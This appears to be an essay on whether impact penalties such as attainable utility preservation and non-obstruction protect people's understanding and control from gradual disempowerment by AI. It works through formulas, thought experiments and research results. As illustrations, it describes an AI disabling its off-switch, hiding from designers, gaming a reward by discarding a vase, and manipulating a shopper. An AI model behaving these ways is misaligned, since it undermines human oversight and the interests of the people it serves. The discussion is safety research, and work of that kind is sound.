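# Does protecting people's ability to achieve their goals also protect their understanding and control?

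## The proposal and the worry it is meant to answer

An impact measure is a number that expresses how much an AI system's action changes things. AI safety researchers proposed using such measures to penalize high-impact actions. An AI that learns from rewards would receive less reward for these actions, so it would tend to leave alone whatever its task gives it no reason to change. Some of these measures track attainable utility, which is how well someone could still achieve a range of goals after the AI has acted. A penalty for reducing people's attainable utility looks like a broad safeguard, because it covers goals that nobody thought to write down. It is less clear whether it also protects people's understanding of the systems they depend on, and the control that comes with that understanding.

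In an imaginary town, an AI system runs the water plant, the buses, the clinic's bookings and the budget. The taps work and the buses are on time. Twenty years ago, a few dozen residents could have explained why a valve on the north main closes at night, or which line of the budget paid for the school roof. They have since retired, and nobody replaced them because a replacement would have had nothing to do. A resident who wants a new bus stop asks for one and usually gets it within a week. Nobody knows why some requests fail, or what the town gave up elsewhere when one succeeded. The residents can get more done than their parents could, but they no longer know how or why any of it works. Nothing broke during this change. Would a penalty on reducing people's abilities have restrained the AI at any stage?

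Attainable utility is how well someone can expect to achieve a given goal from the present situation if they set out to pursue it. The residents therefore have some attainable utility for closing the high street to lorries even if none of them wants to close it. The goal set is the collection of possible goals for which one computes attainable utility, so a loss that affects none of those goals does not change the measurement.

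Understanding here means having a model of one's situation good enough to predict the effects of one's choices and to notice when something is wrong. This takes more than access to an explanation. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026), a paper on people's reliance on chatbots, warns that users can keep the illusion of understanding, because an explanation is always available, while they lose the ability to audit it. The town's AI could produce a paragraph about the valve on request, but the residents understand the valve only if they could tell a wrong paragraph from a right one.

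People have control when what happens depends on their own choices, including a later choice to change course. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) borrows a distinction from neuroscience and psychology between the sense of agency and the actual ability to cause outcomes. It argues that people can lose the ability while still feeling in control. A survey showing that residents are content would therefore not establish that the town is in control of itself. A long record of granted requests would not establish it either, if the residents could not go back to running the buses themselves when they wanted to.

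### How the penalty works

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, developed a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from how designers work. They give an AI a reward function, watch what it does, and correct the function when it misbehaves. The correction comes too late if the damage is irreversible. A better reward function won't repair an expensive machine that a factory robot has already smashed. But such damage tends to hurt many goals at once, as spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An AI that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has told it which one that is.

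To turn this into a number, the designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best expected return on that goal if the AI takes action a in situation s and then does as well as it can for that goal from there on. The penalty adds up how far the action moves each of these values from where doing nothing would leave it:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

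The AI then learns from an adjusted reward:

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the task itself. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer picks λ, and a larger λ makes the AI more cautious.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, a clean floor and a supply of widgets, whose values are 10 and 8 if it stands still. A shortcut past some paint cans would knock them over, reducing the clean-floor value to 6 and leaving the widget value at 8. The penalty is 4, which is divided by a scale of 18 and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the default that Turner and colleagues used, the shortcut reduces the robot's reward by about 0.15. The robot will take a detour if that reduces its reward by less.

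The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds an AI getting better at the correct goal. It counts gains because an AI that expects its designers to switch it off would increase its abilities, compared with being off, by hiding from them. If the penalty counted only losses, the AI could hide without being penalized.

The other choice is the baseline, the situation the measure compares an action's result with. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, not with a world in which the AI never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline were a world in which the robot never acted, the vase would count as impact for as long as it stayed intact, so the robot might collect its reward and then throw the vase away.

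Comparing one step at a time can miss effects that take time to appear, even with a perfect model of the world. The paper illustrates this with an AI that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose single auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step ought to carry a large penalty. But if the AI does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the best achievable return is almost the same either way and the penalty is only 1. If the formula compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future reward, or 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. The paper's remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction before comparing.

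### Whose ability counts

The AUP formula concerns only what the AI could achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, still describes it as penalizing changes in the agent's own ability to optimize auxiliary rewards. Applied as written, the formula captures little of what happens to the town. The AI can run the pumps equally well whether or not any resident knows how they work, so its Q values don't change if the residents forget.

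AUP offers people some indirect protection by keeping the AI open to correction. But a designer has to notice a mistake before correcting it. If nobody can recognize mistakes any more, the AI may go uncorrected even though it remains open to correction. The method therefore assumes that people can still recognize mistakes, which is in doubt here.

The natural fix is to measure people's abilities instead of the AI's. This fits the idea behind AUP rather well, because Turner came to argue that impact happens to agents, not to the world itself. For example, scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach is a vast physical change but no loss to anyone. On that view, an AI's impact on people is the change in their ability to get what they want, and the AI's own abilities are a stand-in for it. The stand-in is convenient because an AI can learn its own Q values by ordinary reinforcement learning,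 whereas computing what people could achieve requires a model of people.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out to build the human version. AUP and its relatives, they observe, work "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". Their basic quantity is a person's capability C to attain a goal g from situation s. If s already satisfies the goal, C is 1. If the story has ended without the goal being met, C is 0. In every other case

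C(s) = γ × the expected value of C(s′)

where s′ is the next situation and γ a discount for delay. To compute the expectation, the AI needs a model of what the person would do if they had goal g (the human policy), a model of what other people would do, and its own plan of action. The result is a discounted probability of success. A further formula combines the capabilities for all the goals in the set into one figure for a person's power, so that someone who could attain any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

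The measure can serve as a target to raise or as a limit on harm. As a limit, it is close to what Turner later called non-obstruction, the condition that switching on an AI leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in the goal set.

That expectation takes the AI's own plan of action into account, so the formula measures assisted ability, the utility people can attain with the AI present and working. In the town, a resident who wants a bus stop will very likely get one, so C is high, and the resident's ignorance of how it came about does not affect the calculation. Unassisted ability, computed with the AI absent, could be close to zero at the same moment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that to make their system reduce people's dependence on it, one would have to force the AI to assume a small chance that it will turn into an agent that acts at random, or even one that works to minimize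 people's power. Without that added assumption, the formula does not penalize dependence on a reliable AI.

### Christiano's scenario

The worry predates the AUP paper. In 2018, Turner posted online a list of properties that a good impact measure should have. Among other things, it should work alongside any goal, need no knowledge of human values, and penalize effects in proportion to their size and irreversibility. One reader doubted that a measure without knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still let an AI be useful. The reader's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the top professionals at the board game Go. If people had cared above all about being the best Go players, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, though it changed very little in the physical world. Turner replied that anyone making this objection should first come up with a terrible scenario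 that has low objective impact. He had not yet seen one, but he allowed that one could exist.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered him that people will want AI systems to help them out of a difficult position by negotiating and enforcing agreements about dangerous technology, improving institutions, and helping to build better AI. The terrible outcome he expected by default was that AI would make the world change faster and grow more complicated, while people had less and less grip on what was happening. Eventually they would have to rely on AI to achieve anything, and by doing so they would give up the ability to choose their own direction. This might end in disaster, but the cause would be that people had very little idea what was going on and felt unable to stop and think because they did not trust everyone else to wait. It would not be that an AI meant to have a small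 impact had a large one. He thought a drift over months or years was more likely than a sudden failure.

Strictly, this is not what Turner had asked for, because Christiano's world is high-impact. Christiano argued that the good version of that future changes just as much, and asked in what sense the terrible situations involve more objective impact than the help people wanted in the first place. A penalty on the amount of change cannot separate the two. Christiano saw a use for low-impact AI in a world that had agreed not to transform itself and feared doing so by accident, but he thought such a world unlikely. Turner replied that limits on each agent's impact could at least slow things down.

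Turner returned to the scenario in April 2019, after Oliver Habryka, explaining a grant he had recommended for Turner's research, wrote that he expected little concrete progress from impact measures on the core problems of alignment. Turner asked other researchers why they might share that view and gave himself five minutes to list his own reasons. One was that it was unclear how an impact measure would help against a gradual drift off the rails, and he quoted Christiano's comment in support. He said that he either agreed with each item on the list or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise it.

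Neither man was discussing a penalty on lost human ability. Such a penalty is more likely to prevent Christiano's scenario than a penalty on change in general, because people who have lost the power to choose their direction seem to have lost an ability. One side holds that people need understanding to achieve most goals, so an AI that erodes it will lower their attainable utility and incur the penalty. The other side holds that ability can persist or even grow while understanding disappears, because the AI supplies whatever people no longer know, so the penalty never applies.

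### The nearest thing to a test

No published experiment appears to have tested that disagreement directly, so most of the evidence has to come from work on related questions. The closest attempt is *Epistemic Side Effects* by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023). They use the term for changes in what people know or believe that an AI causes without having been told to. They gave a simulated robot an extra reward in proportion to how well a human could be expected to do afterwards. In an earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, they suggested computing that expectation by sampling goals the human might have, which together are very nearly a goal set, and working out how the human would act on each.

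In a toy kitchen, a robot cooked a meal and left before a human came in. The human could not see inside closed cupboards and did not know what the robot had done. An ordinary robot put all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard to save time. A human who looked for the dishes in their old place lost 7 points searching, and one who would check only a single cupboard never finished the task. With the extra reward, the robot lost 4 points by putting everything back where the human expected it. It also walked around a "Wet Floor" sign that the ordinary robot knocked over, which saved the human from a fall that would have lost 10 points. A third robot had the same extra reward but assumed that the human could see everything, and it knocked the sign over too.

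This supports the view that lost knowledge shows up as lost ability, at least in a small world where the researchers wrote the human's behaviour by hand. The last of the five trials is a counterexample. One cupboard held expired food, and a human who saw it would eat it and fall ill. The robot shut the door so that the human wouldn't find out about the food, and the human scored better as a result. As Klassen and colleagues say, the extra reward discourages a false belief only insofar as the belief lowers the human's return.

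The timing of the experiment also favours the optimistic reading. The robot has gone by the time the human acts, so the experiment tests what the human can do unassisted, using only what they know. But the town's AI is still there when the resident asks for a bus stop, and it can make up for the resident's ignorance every time.

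## The case that lost understanding shows up as lost ability

If people mostly have to act on their own knowledge, as the human in the kitchen did, a penalty on lost ability will protect understanding without anyone having to define it. The argument has four steps:

1. Most goals require people to choose actions that fit their situation.
2. Choosing such actions requires a model of the situation.
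3. So people who lose the model lose attainable utility for many goals at once.
4. So a penalty computed over a broad goal set registers the loss.

Suppose the valve on the town's north main closes at night because the old pipe beyond it would burst under full night-time pressure. A resident who knows this can fill a swimming pool at noon instead of midnight, object to a plan for flats on top of the pipe, and tell a repair crew where to dig. Forgetting this would make all three harder. If the set of goals covered enough of ordinary life, the loss would show up as reduced ability to achieve them, even if nobody had listed knowledge of the valve as a goal.

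The argument covers most goals, but not all, since a resident who wants to sit in the park can do so whatever the valve is doing. Some people also dispute that acting well requires a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. The critics' main reply is that even if somebody must have the model, it may be the AI.

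### Non-obstruction

Non-obstruction, which Turner proposed in 2020, fits this argument closely. He imagined a game between a person and an AI, in which the person first decides whether to switch the AI on. A goal P is a rule that gives a payoff to each way the game can end. The human policy for P, written pol(P), is what the person would do if P were their goal. Let V(P, on) be the payoff the person can expect if they switch the AI on and follow pol(P), and V(P, off) the payoff they can expect if they leave it off and follow pol(P). The AI is non-obstructive for a goal set S if

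V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

Turner allowed a small tolerance and suggested measuring the payoff over a reasonable period, such as a year. He also left out silly goals, such as nobody ever activating an AI, which every AI obstructs.

In his example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses pancakes as the ending. If each ending has a payoff of 1 for someone who wants it and 0 for anyone else, switching on the AI takes a pancake-lover from 0 to 1 and a dog-lover from 1 to 0, so the AI obstructs the dog-lover. An AI that always chose dogs would obstruct the donut-lover instead. Any AI that fixes the ending in advance has this problem, because its plan doesn't depend on what the person wants, whereas pol(P) does. To pass the test for a wide goal set, the AI has to leave people later choices that matter or act on whatever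 they ask for, as the town's AI does.

Turner expected the condition to cover gradual losses as well as sudden ones. His list of obstructive systems includes both a machine that turns everything into paperclips and AI systems below human level that gradually reduce people's autonomy and control over the future. He did not prove that the inequality fails in such cases, but the human policy is the best reason to expect that it does.

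In the AUP formula, each Q value assumes that the agent does as well as possible after its first action. Suppose a designer applied the same assumption to a person who has forgotten the three-digit code to a safe that allows one attempt. Some sequence of digits opens the safe whether or not the person remembers it, so their attainable utility stays at 1. If the formula instead used what the person would actually do, their chance of opening it would fall to 1 in 1,000.

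Turner thought that any analysis of this kind would be obviously flawed if it ignored people's cognitive abilities. He pointed out that if people were far more intelligent, switching on the paperclip machine might do them very little harm, because they could stop it from getting in their way. How much an AI obstructs people therefore depends on what they know and can work out, as well as on what the AI does.

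The human policy also explains why manipulation counts as obstruction. Turner's example is a person who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If they end up buying blue shoes no matter what they originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated them. Suppose the shop sells blue, red and black shoes, and the customer could have found any of them without help. Attainable utility stays at 1 for the goal of buying blue shoes and falls from 1 to 0 for red and for black. The AI can't escape the penalty by making the customer like blue, because attainable utility is still measured against the customer's original goal.

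Ignorance and manipulation reduce attainable utility in different ways. The manipulated customer's choice no longer depends on what they want. A resident who has forgotten about the valve still acts on what they want, but their choice no longer depends on the facts, so they try to fill the pool at midnight. The formula counts both losses the same way.

Using non-obstruction as a penalty goes further than Turner did. He offered it as a way to think about why people want AI systems they can correct, not as a constraint for an AI to follow, and he conceded that nobody can write down a person's policy for every goal. One reader showed how a strict version could work against understanding. Suppose people can't yet tell which of two goals they have, and their current plan serves one well and the other badly. An AI knows of a compromise that does 99% as well for the first goal and far better for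 the second. If the AI told people about the compromise, they might adopt it, which would slightly lower their attainable utility for the first goal, so a strictly non-obstructive AI wouldn't tell them. Turner's tolerance could allow a loss of 1%, but not a large one. The reader suggested comparing the AI's effect with what people could do if the AI were off and they had all of its knowledge.

The usual comparison, with the AI turned off, has its own problems when a loss is slow. The researchers Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt also linked non-obstruction to vigilance, meaning that a person asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for them.

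### What worse information costs

The statistician David Blackwell proved an exact version of the claim that people with worse information can achieve less. He defined a source of information by how likely it is to give each signal in each possible state of the world. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source more informative than another if, for any decision, a person using it can match any expected result that the other source allows. He proved that this holds exactly when someone could produce the poorer source's signals by adding noise to the richer one's.

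QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the easy direction as imitation. Suppose a gauge reads high, middle or low with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% when a pipe leaks, and the reverse when it doesn't. The gauge's owner can toss a coin to count each middle reading as high or low, which turns it into a two-reading gauge that is right 75% of the time. The owner can therefore do anything that someone with only the two-reading gauge can do, but that person can't recover the middle reading.

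The converse is harder to prove and matters more here. If nobody could produce the old source's signals by adding noise to the new source's, then people do worse on at least one decision with the new source. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for a world with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) gave a new proof of a more general result and removed a restriction to sources with finitely many outcomes. So when information gets worse in this sense, people become less able to achieve at least one goal, and a set of all possible goals must include that goal.

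Suppose one of the town's two mains is leaking, each is equally likely to be leaking, and there is time to send a crew to only one. A gauge identifies the leaking main 90% of the time, so residents who follow it succeed with probability 0.9. If someone replaces the gauge with a coin flip, that probability falls to 0.5, and attainable utility for the goal of fixing the leak drops by 0.4. Attainable utility for the goal of repainting the pump house doesn't change, because the painters would do the same work whatever the gauge read. If four goals in a set of ten depend on the gauge to this degree and the other six don't depend on it, the average loss is 0.16.

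People can also lose nothing when a fact is hidden from them, even if their goal depends on it. Suppose the leak is in the north main 95% of the time. Even when the gauge points south, there is about a 68% chance that the leak is in the north. Residents who only want to send the crew to the right place should therefore send it north every time, and they will succeed 95% of the time with or without the gauge. Now suppose a hospital stands over the south main, so that fixing a leak there is worth twenty times as much as fixing one in the north. If fixing a north leak is worth 1, the gauge raises the best plan's expected value from 1.0 to about 1.76. A set of everyday goals could easily miss knowledge that people need only when something unusual happens.

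Blackwell's ranking is also incomplete, because in many pairs of sources, neither is a noisier copy of the other. That may well be true in the town, where the residents have lost what the retired engineers knew about pipes and gained whatever they learn from the AI's answers to their requests. If so, some goals have become harder and others easier. A test that requires every goal to be at least as achievable as before would detect the loss, provided the set included a goal that had become harder. But a single total for a person's power, like the one Heitzig and Potham compute, could still go up.

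### Information that people cannot use

The theorem compares people who know how reliable each source is, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. People whose understanding is fading may do none of these things.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studied what happens to people who misread evidence. In one example, a person chooses between doing nothing, which is worth 0, and a gamble that wins 20 or loses 30. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The person first puts that chance at 50%, then sees evidence that should raise it to about 56%. They overreact, raise it to 62.5%, and take the gamble, losing about 1.9 on average. With no evidence, they would have declined the gamble and lost nothing.

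People who underreact to information can be better off with a vaguer report. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a detailed report puts the chance of winning a gamble at 0, 62.5% or 87.5%, and a vague report merges the upper two cases into one at 75%. Someone who moves only halfway from 50% towards the right answer will believe 62.5% after the vague report's good news, and will rightly gamble. After the detailed report's middle result, they will believe only about 56%, and will wrongly hold back. With Whitmeyer's payoffs, their average return is 5 with the vague report and about 4.6 with the detailed one. He also proves a result about people whose belief depends only on what the correct belief is, and not on the source of the information. Among them, only those who follow Bayes' rule exactly never lose from more information and sometimes gain.

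This weakens the link between lost information and lost ability. If people misread what they see, taking some of it away can leave them no worse off, or even better off, like the human in Klassen and colleagues' kitchen example who scored higher for never seeing the expired food. People can also keep all their information but lose the skill of reading it. Blackwell's theorem assumes that skill, so it doesn't cover this loss, but the human policy does. A resident who can still see the gauge but no longer knows what its needle means will send the crew to the right main about half the time, the same as if the gauge were gone.

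### Why wide-ranging ability requires a model

Losing one's whole picture of how the town works is much worse than losing a gauge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Here, a model means estimates, within some margin of error, of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. The theorem bears on this larger loss and on Brooks's claim that capable agents can do without such a picture.

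Their proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a resident knows that a sticky valve opens on 70% of attempts, and someone offers them a bet on 100 attempts. They win if they correctly predict whether the valve will open more than k times. With k at 60 they should predict "more", and with k at 80 they should predict "not more". An observer who varies k will see the prediction switch at around 70, and can conclude that the valve opens about 70% of the time. If the resident is good at such bets for every action in every situation, their choices reveal the whole model.

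The margin of error depends on how capable the agent is. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Even a rather unreliable agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that handles 51 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.1 must have a model accurate to within about 0.11. If its failure rate is 0.5, the margin widens only to about 0.14.

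It follows that if no accurate model can be recovered from a person's choices, that person must be failing too often at some of these goals. This supports the step from a lost model to lost ability. The goals can be few and simple, since Richens and colleagues' proof uses only n of them, each an either-or choice like the bet on the valve.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees everything and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Real towns and real people don't meet these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. The version for random behaviour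 requires a failure rate below one half and yields less accurate estimates than the version for predictable agents, but it still shows that acting partly at random doesn't let an agent manage without a model.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated their central assumption. They built a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, and trained agents on increasing amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the agent's model. The researchers still recovered models with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for applying the result to people, who are also better at some goals than others, though the environment was tiny.

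The requirement does not hold for agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the environment's probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only such goals and is perfect at them. A resident who gets everything by making a single request is more like that agent than like a resident who plans a bus route, finds the money and persuades the neighbours.

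The requirement doesn't cover rare events either. With the same 51 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the margin of error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.02, so the agent's model could assign it a probability of zero. Understanding, as defined earlier, includes noticing when something is wrong, and serious faults are often rare. People could stay capable over a wide range of goals while losing that part of their understanding.

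Richens and colleagues argue that an older result, the good regulator theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows much less than people often cite it for. The popular reading is that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system, which would settle the matter without all these conditions. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way, but the response could be the same in every situation, so a thermostat stuck on "off" would count as a model of the house.

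The newer theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. An experienced plumber's habits might encode a great deal about the north main, even if the plumber could neither explain the pipes nor predict how a new pump would affect them. The theorem also applies to any system that turns goals and past events into actions. When a resident states a goal and the AI carries it out, that system is the resident and the AI together. Their joint success requires a model somewhere in the pair, but the theorem allows the AI to hold all of it.

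## The case that ability can outlast understanding

People already divide knowledge this way when they hire professionals. Winning a lawsuit takes legal knowledge, but the client can leave all of it to the lawyer.

### Substitution

The argument that people who lose their model also lose attainable utility holds only if they choose the actions themselves. When a resident asks the town's AI to fill a swimming pool, the AI picks the hour, so it needs to know about the valve on the north main. The resident only needs to know what they want and how to ask for it.

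Suppose a resident working alone fills the pool at the first attempt 90% of the time if they know about the valve and 30% of the time if they don't, while the AI succeeds 98% of the time for anyone who asks. Forgetting about the valve then lowers attainable utility by 0.6 when the AI is off, but doesn't lower it when the AI is on. With the AI's help, a resident who doesn't know about the valve succeeds more often than an informed resident working alone.

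Turner described an extreme case of this when he proposed non-obstruction. On each turn, a person names a goal and takes an action, and the AI does whatever is best for that goal given what the person is doing. Turner thought that such an AI could in theory be as helpful as possible for the vast majority of goals, though he expected that in practice it would have to help less with each goal to help with more of them. With this AI, the human policy for a goal is just to name the goal, so people could forget nearly everything else without affecting the result.

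Some people would welcome this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the worry that people will gradually lose influence to AI systems, points out that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation". Control, as defined earlier, includes a later choice to change course, but a supporter of substitution can treat that choice as one more request to the AI. For example, if the residents want to run the buses themselves again, they can ask it to train drivers.

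People who know little may still ask for the wrong thing. For example, a resident might request a bus stop without knowing that the money will come from funding for the clinic's van. The resident has succeeded if their goal was simply a bus stop, but failed if it was a bus stop that took no money from the clinic. They had no reason to mention the clinic, but a good enough assistant would have asked. The substitution argument therefore works only if the AI finds out what people mean as well as doing what they say, and people who have lost their understanding will struggle to tell whether their AI does this. If a measure of ability assumes such an AI, measured ability will stay high even if they don't have one.

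A defender of the penalty can reply that the measure should count the risk that the AI fails. Heitzig and Potham do this by assuming a small chance that the AI acts randomly or is hostile, which gives some weight to what people could achieve without help. But that weight depends on the assumed chance of failure, so the more reliable the AI is assumed to be, the less the penalty protects what people know. The penalty also protects only knowledge that would help in the failures the designers had in mind. Residents who could work the pumps by hand for a week might be ready for a breakdown but still not know how the AI spends the budget.

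### Goals of knowing

A more direct repair is to add goals that are themselves forms of understanding, such as explaining why the valve closes at night or predicting what would happen if the north pump stopped. If the residents became unable to do these things, they would lose attainable utility, however many bus stops they had gained.

The designers would have to word these goals so that residents must produce the answer alone, as in an exam with the AI switched off. Otherwise, a resident whose goal is to give the council an explanation could read out one that the AI wrote.

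The goal also needs a deadline, because attainable utility is what someone could achieve if they set out to, and that depends on how long they have. Suppose the goal is for at least one resident to pass an exam on the water network. Before the engineers retired, someone could almost certainly have passed it the next day, and now nobody could. But with the AI as a tutor, a resident who starts studying today has a 90% chance of passing within a year. Attainable utility has therefore fallen from about 1 to 0 if the deadline is tomorrow, but only to 0.9 if it is a year away, even though nobody in town knows anything about the network now.

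The longer deadline protects the opportunity to learn. An AI would incur the penalty if it destroyed the network's old plans or rebuilt the network in a form that no resident could master in a year. Goals of knowing would therefore cover the part of Christiano's scenario in which the world becomes too complicated for people to follow. They help less in the town, where the pipes are no harder to understand than before but the residents have no reason to study them.

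The shorter deadline protects what people actually know, but it penalizes the AI for making the engineers unnecessary, which it may do just by running the plant well. The designers also have to decide which facts people should know and how many people should know them. The penalty was appealing largely because it seemed to protect understanding without anyone having to define it.

Gains on other goals can also outweigh the loss of these goals. Suppose five out of 100 goals are goals of knowing. Attainable utility falls from 0.9 to 0 for each of the five and rises by 0.05 for each of the other 95. The losses come to 4.5 and the gains to 4.75, so the total rises. A rule that no goal may become less attainable would prevent this loss, but it would also block an AI that helped with everything else and left the residents unable to answer just one exam question.

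### Success without theory

People who lack understanding often won't do badly once the AI is gone, though counting the risk of failure assumes they will. A person can achieve a goal by doing the right thing without knowing why it is right. They can follow a rule, and people can pass on a rule without the reasons for it. So a community can lose the reasons while its members go on succeeding.

A card beside the pump might have instructions to close valve 3 when the red light comes on, wait ten minutes and open valve 5. A resident can follow them with the AI switched off, so unassisted ability also stays high. People can also accept a result because it passes a check. The residents could confirm that a new timetable serves every stop and never puts one bus in two places at once, without knowing how the AI found it.

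The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes what happens when tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin. That is the right response to either cause, so they don't need to know which one it was, and most never find out. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials, and he admired how little each had to know to act correctly. He later made a similar point about rules, writing that people succeed by following rules that they didn't design and often don't know explicitly.

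Hayek's manufacturers differ from the residents in two ways, though. First, they know little about distant events but a great deal about their own workshops, and Hayek thought this local knowledge so valuable that the people who have it should make the decisions. Second, the price works as a signal only because some people know about the shortage and act on it. Hayek thought a handful of such people might be enough, but the few people in the town who had comparable knowledge have retired.

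A defender of the penalty can add that rules without reasons stop working when circumstances change. If a contractor moves the pipes, people who follow the card beside the pump may open the wrong valve, while someone who understood the pumps would notice the mistake. The goal set could include goals that people have to achieve after such a change. But the penalty would count the loss of understanding only in proportion to how likely the change is. If the card works 99 times in 100, and an engineer would prevent half of the failures, having no engineer lowers the town's attainable utility by 0.005. A penalty that small may not affect what the AI does unless the rare failures are the most damaging ones, such as a leak under the hospital.

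### Choosing goals

Understanding also affects which goals people have. A resident can want cheaper water in return for slower repairs only if they know the town could make that trade. Residents who don't know this still ask for bus stops, because they know that people can ask for those.

Attainable utility doesn't account for the chance that anyone will ever adopt a goal. Suppose the set contains ten goals, each with an attainable utility of 0.9, and the residents go from pursuing all ten to pursuing only one. Each goal's attainable utility is still 0.9, so there is no penalty.

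Christiano remarks that people who have to rely on AI to get anywhere give up the ability to choose where they are going. Perhaps the best reading is that they might be able to achieve any goal they could name, but wouldn't know enough to choose among goals.

Philosophers and economists have studied the related problem of adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its preference is a poor justification for keeping them away.

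Attainable utility handles the fox better than a count of satisfied wants does. If the goal set includes eating the grapes, losing access to them counts as a loss, whatever the fox thinks of them. But the fox stops wanting the grapes only after it loses the ability to get them, whereas the residents may lose the desire, or never form it, while they still have the ability.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) describes a case closer to theirs in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. A woman named Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and only later came to think that it violated her rights. She eventually left, and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police. Suppose the police would have acted on a complaint from her all along. Her attainable utility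 for getting them to act would then have been high even when trying hadn't occurred to her, because it measures how well she would have done if she had tried.

A defender could answer that Vasanti's goal was defined too narrowly. She could have had the goal of being safe at home without any idea of her rights, and not knowing them would have led her to pursue it badly. Her attainable utility under the human policy would then have been low, so the missing idea would have shown up as a lost ability. This is a good reply where people already have a broad goal that the missing idea would serve. It works less well for the residents, who might have come to care about something quite new if they had understood how their town worked.

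Accounts of adaptive preferences differ over what is wrong with them, which affects what a goal set could do. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's definition concerns only the process by which a preference forms, which he thought was unconscious, and doesn't refer to an objective idea of well-being. A penalty based only on what people can achieve from now on can't apply that definition, because it ignores how their preferences formed.

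Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen offer a remedy that would fit a goal set more easily. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper on education, explains that they count what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. Designers could choose the goals on that principle, but they would have to judge what people have reason to value, and impact measures were supposed to work without knowledge of human values. The paper's example is young people who had rejected higher education. Some people in that position may have stopped wanting it because they thought they couldn't have it, while others may have considered it and decided against it, and an outsider could easily confuse the two.

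Another reply is to include goals that people might form later. This is formally easy because the auxiliary goals in AUP can be arbitrary reward functions, including ones that nobody has thought of. AUP could then penalize an AI for closing off a possibility before anyone had thought of using it. But including a goal protects people's ability to achieve it without helping them think of it. Designers could add the goal of finding out what one would want after learning more about the alternatives. That is another goal of knowing, and an AI that is ready to explain the alternatives keeps it attainable even if nobody asks.

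### When a faithful assistant narrows people's choices

An AI might also change people's goals just by helping them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that AI systems can deplete people's agency even while doing what their users intend. Drawing on Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, they define agency as the ability to select and pursue goals that serve one's well-being. They object that standard approaches to AI safety treat people's intentions as free from outside influence, even though the AI's help shapes them.

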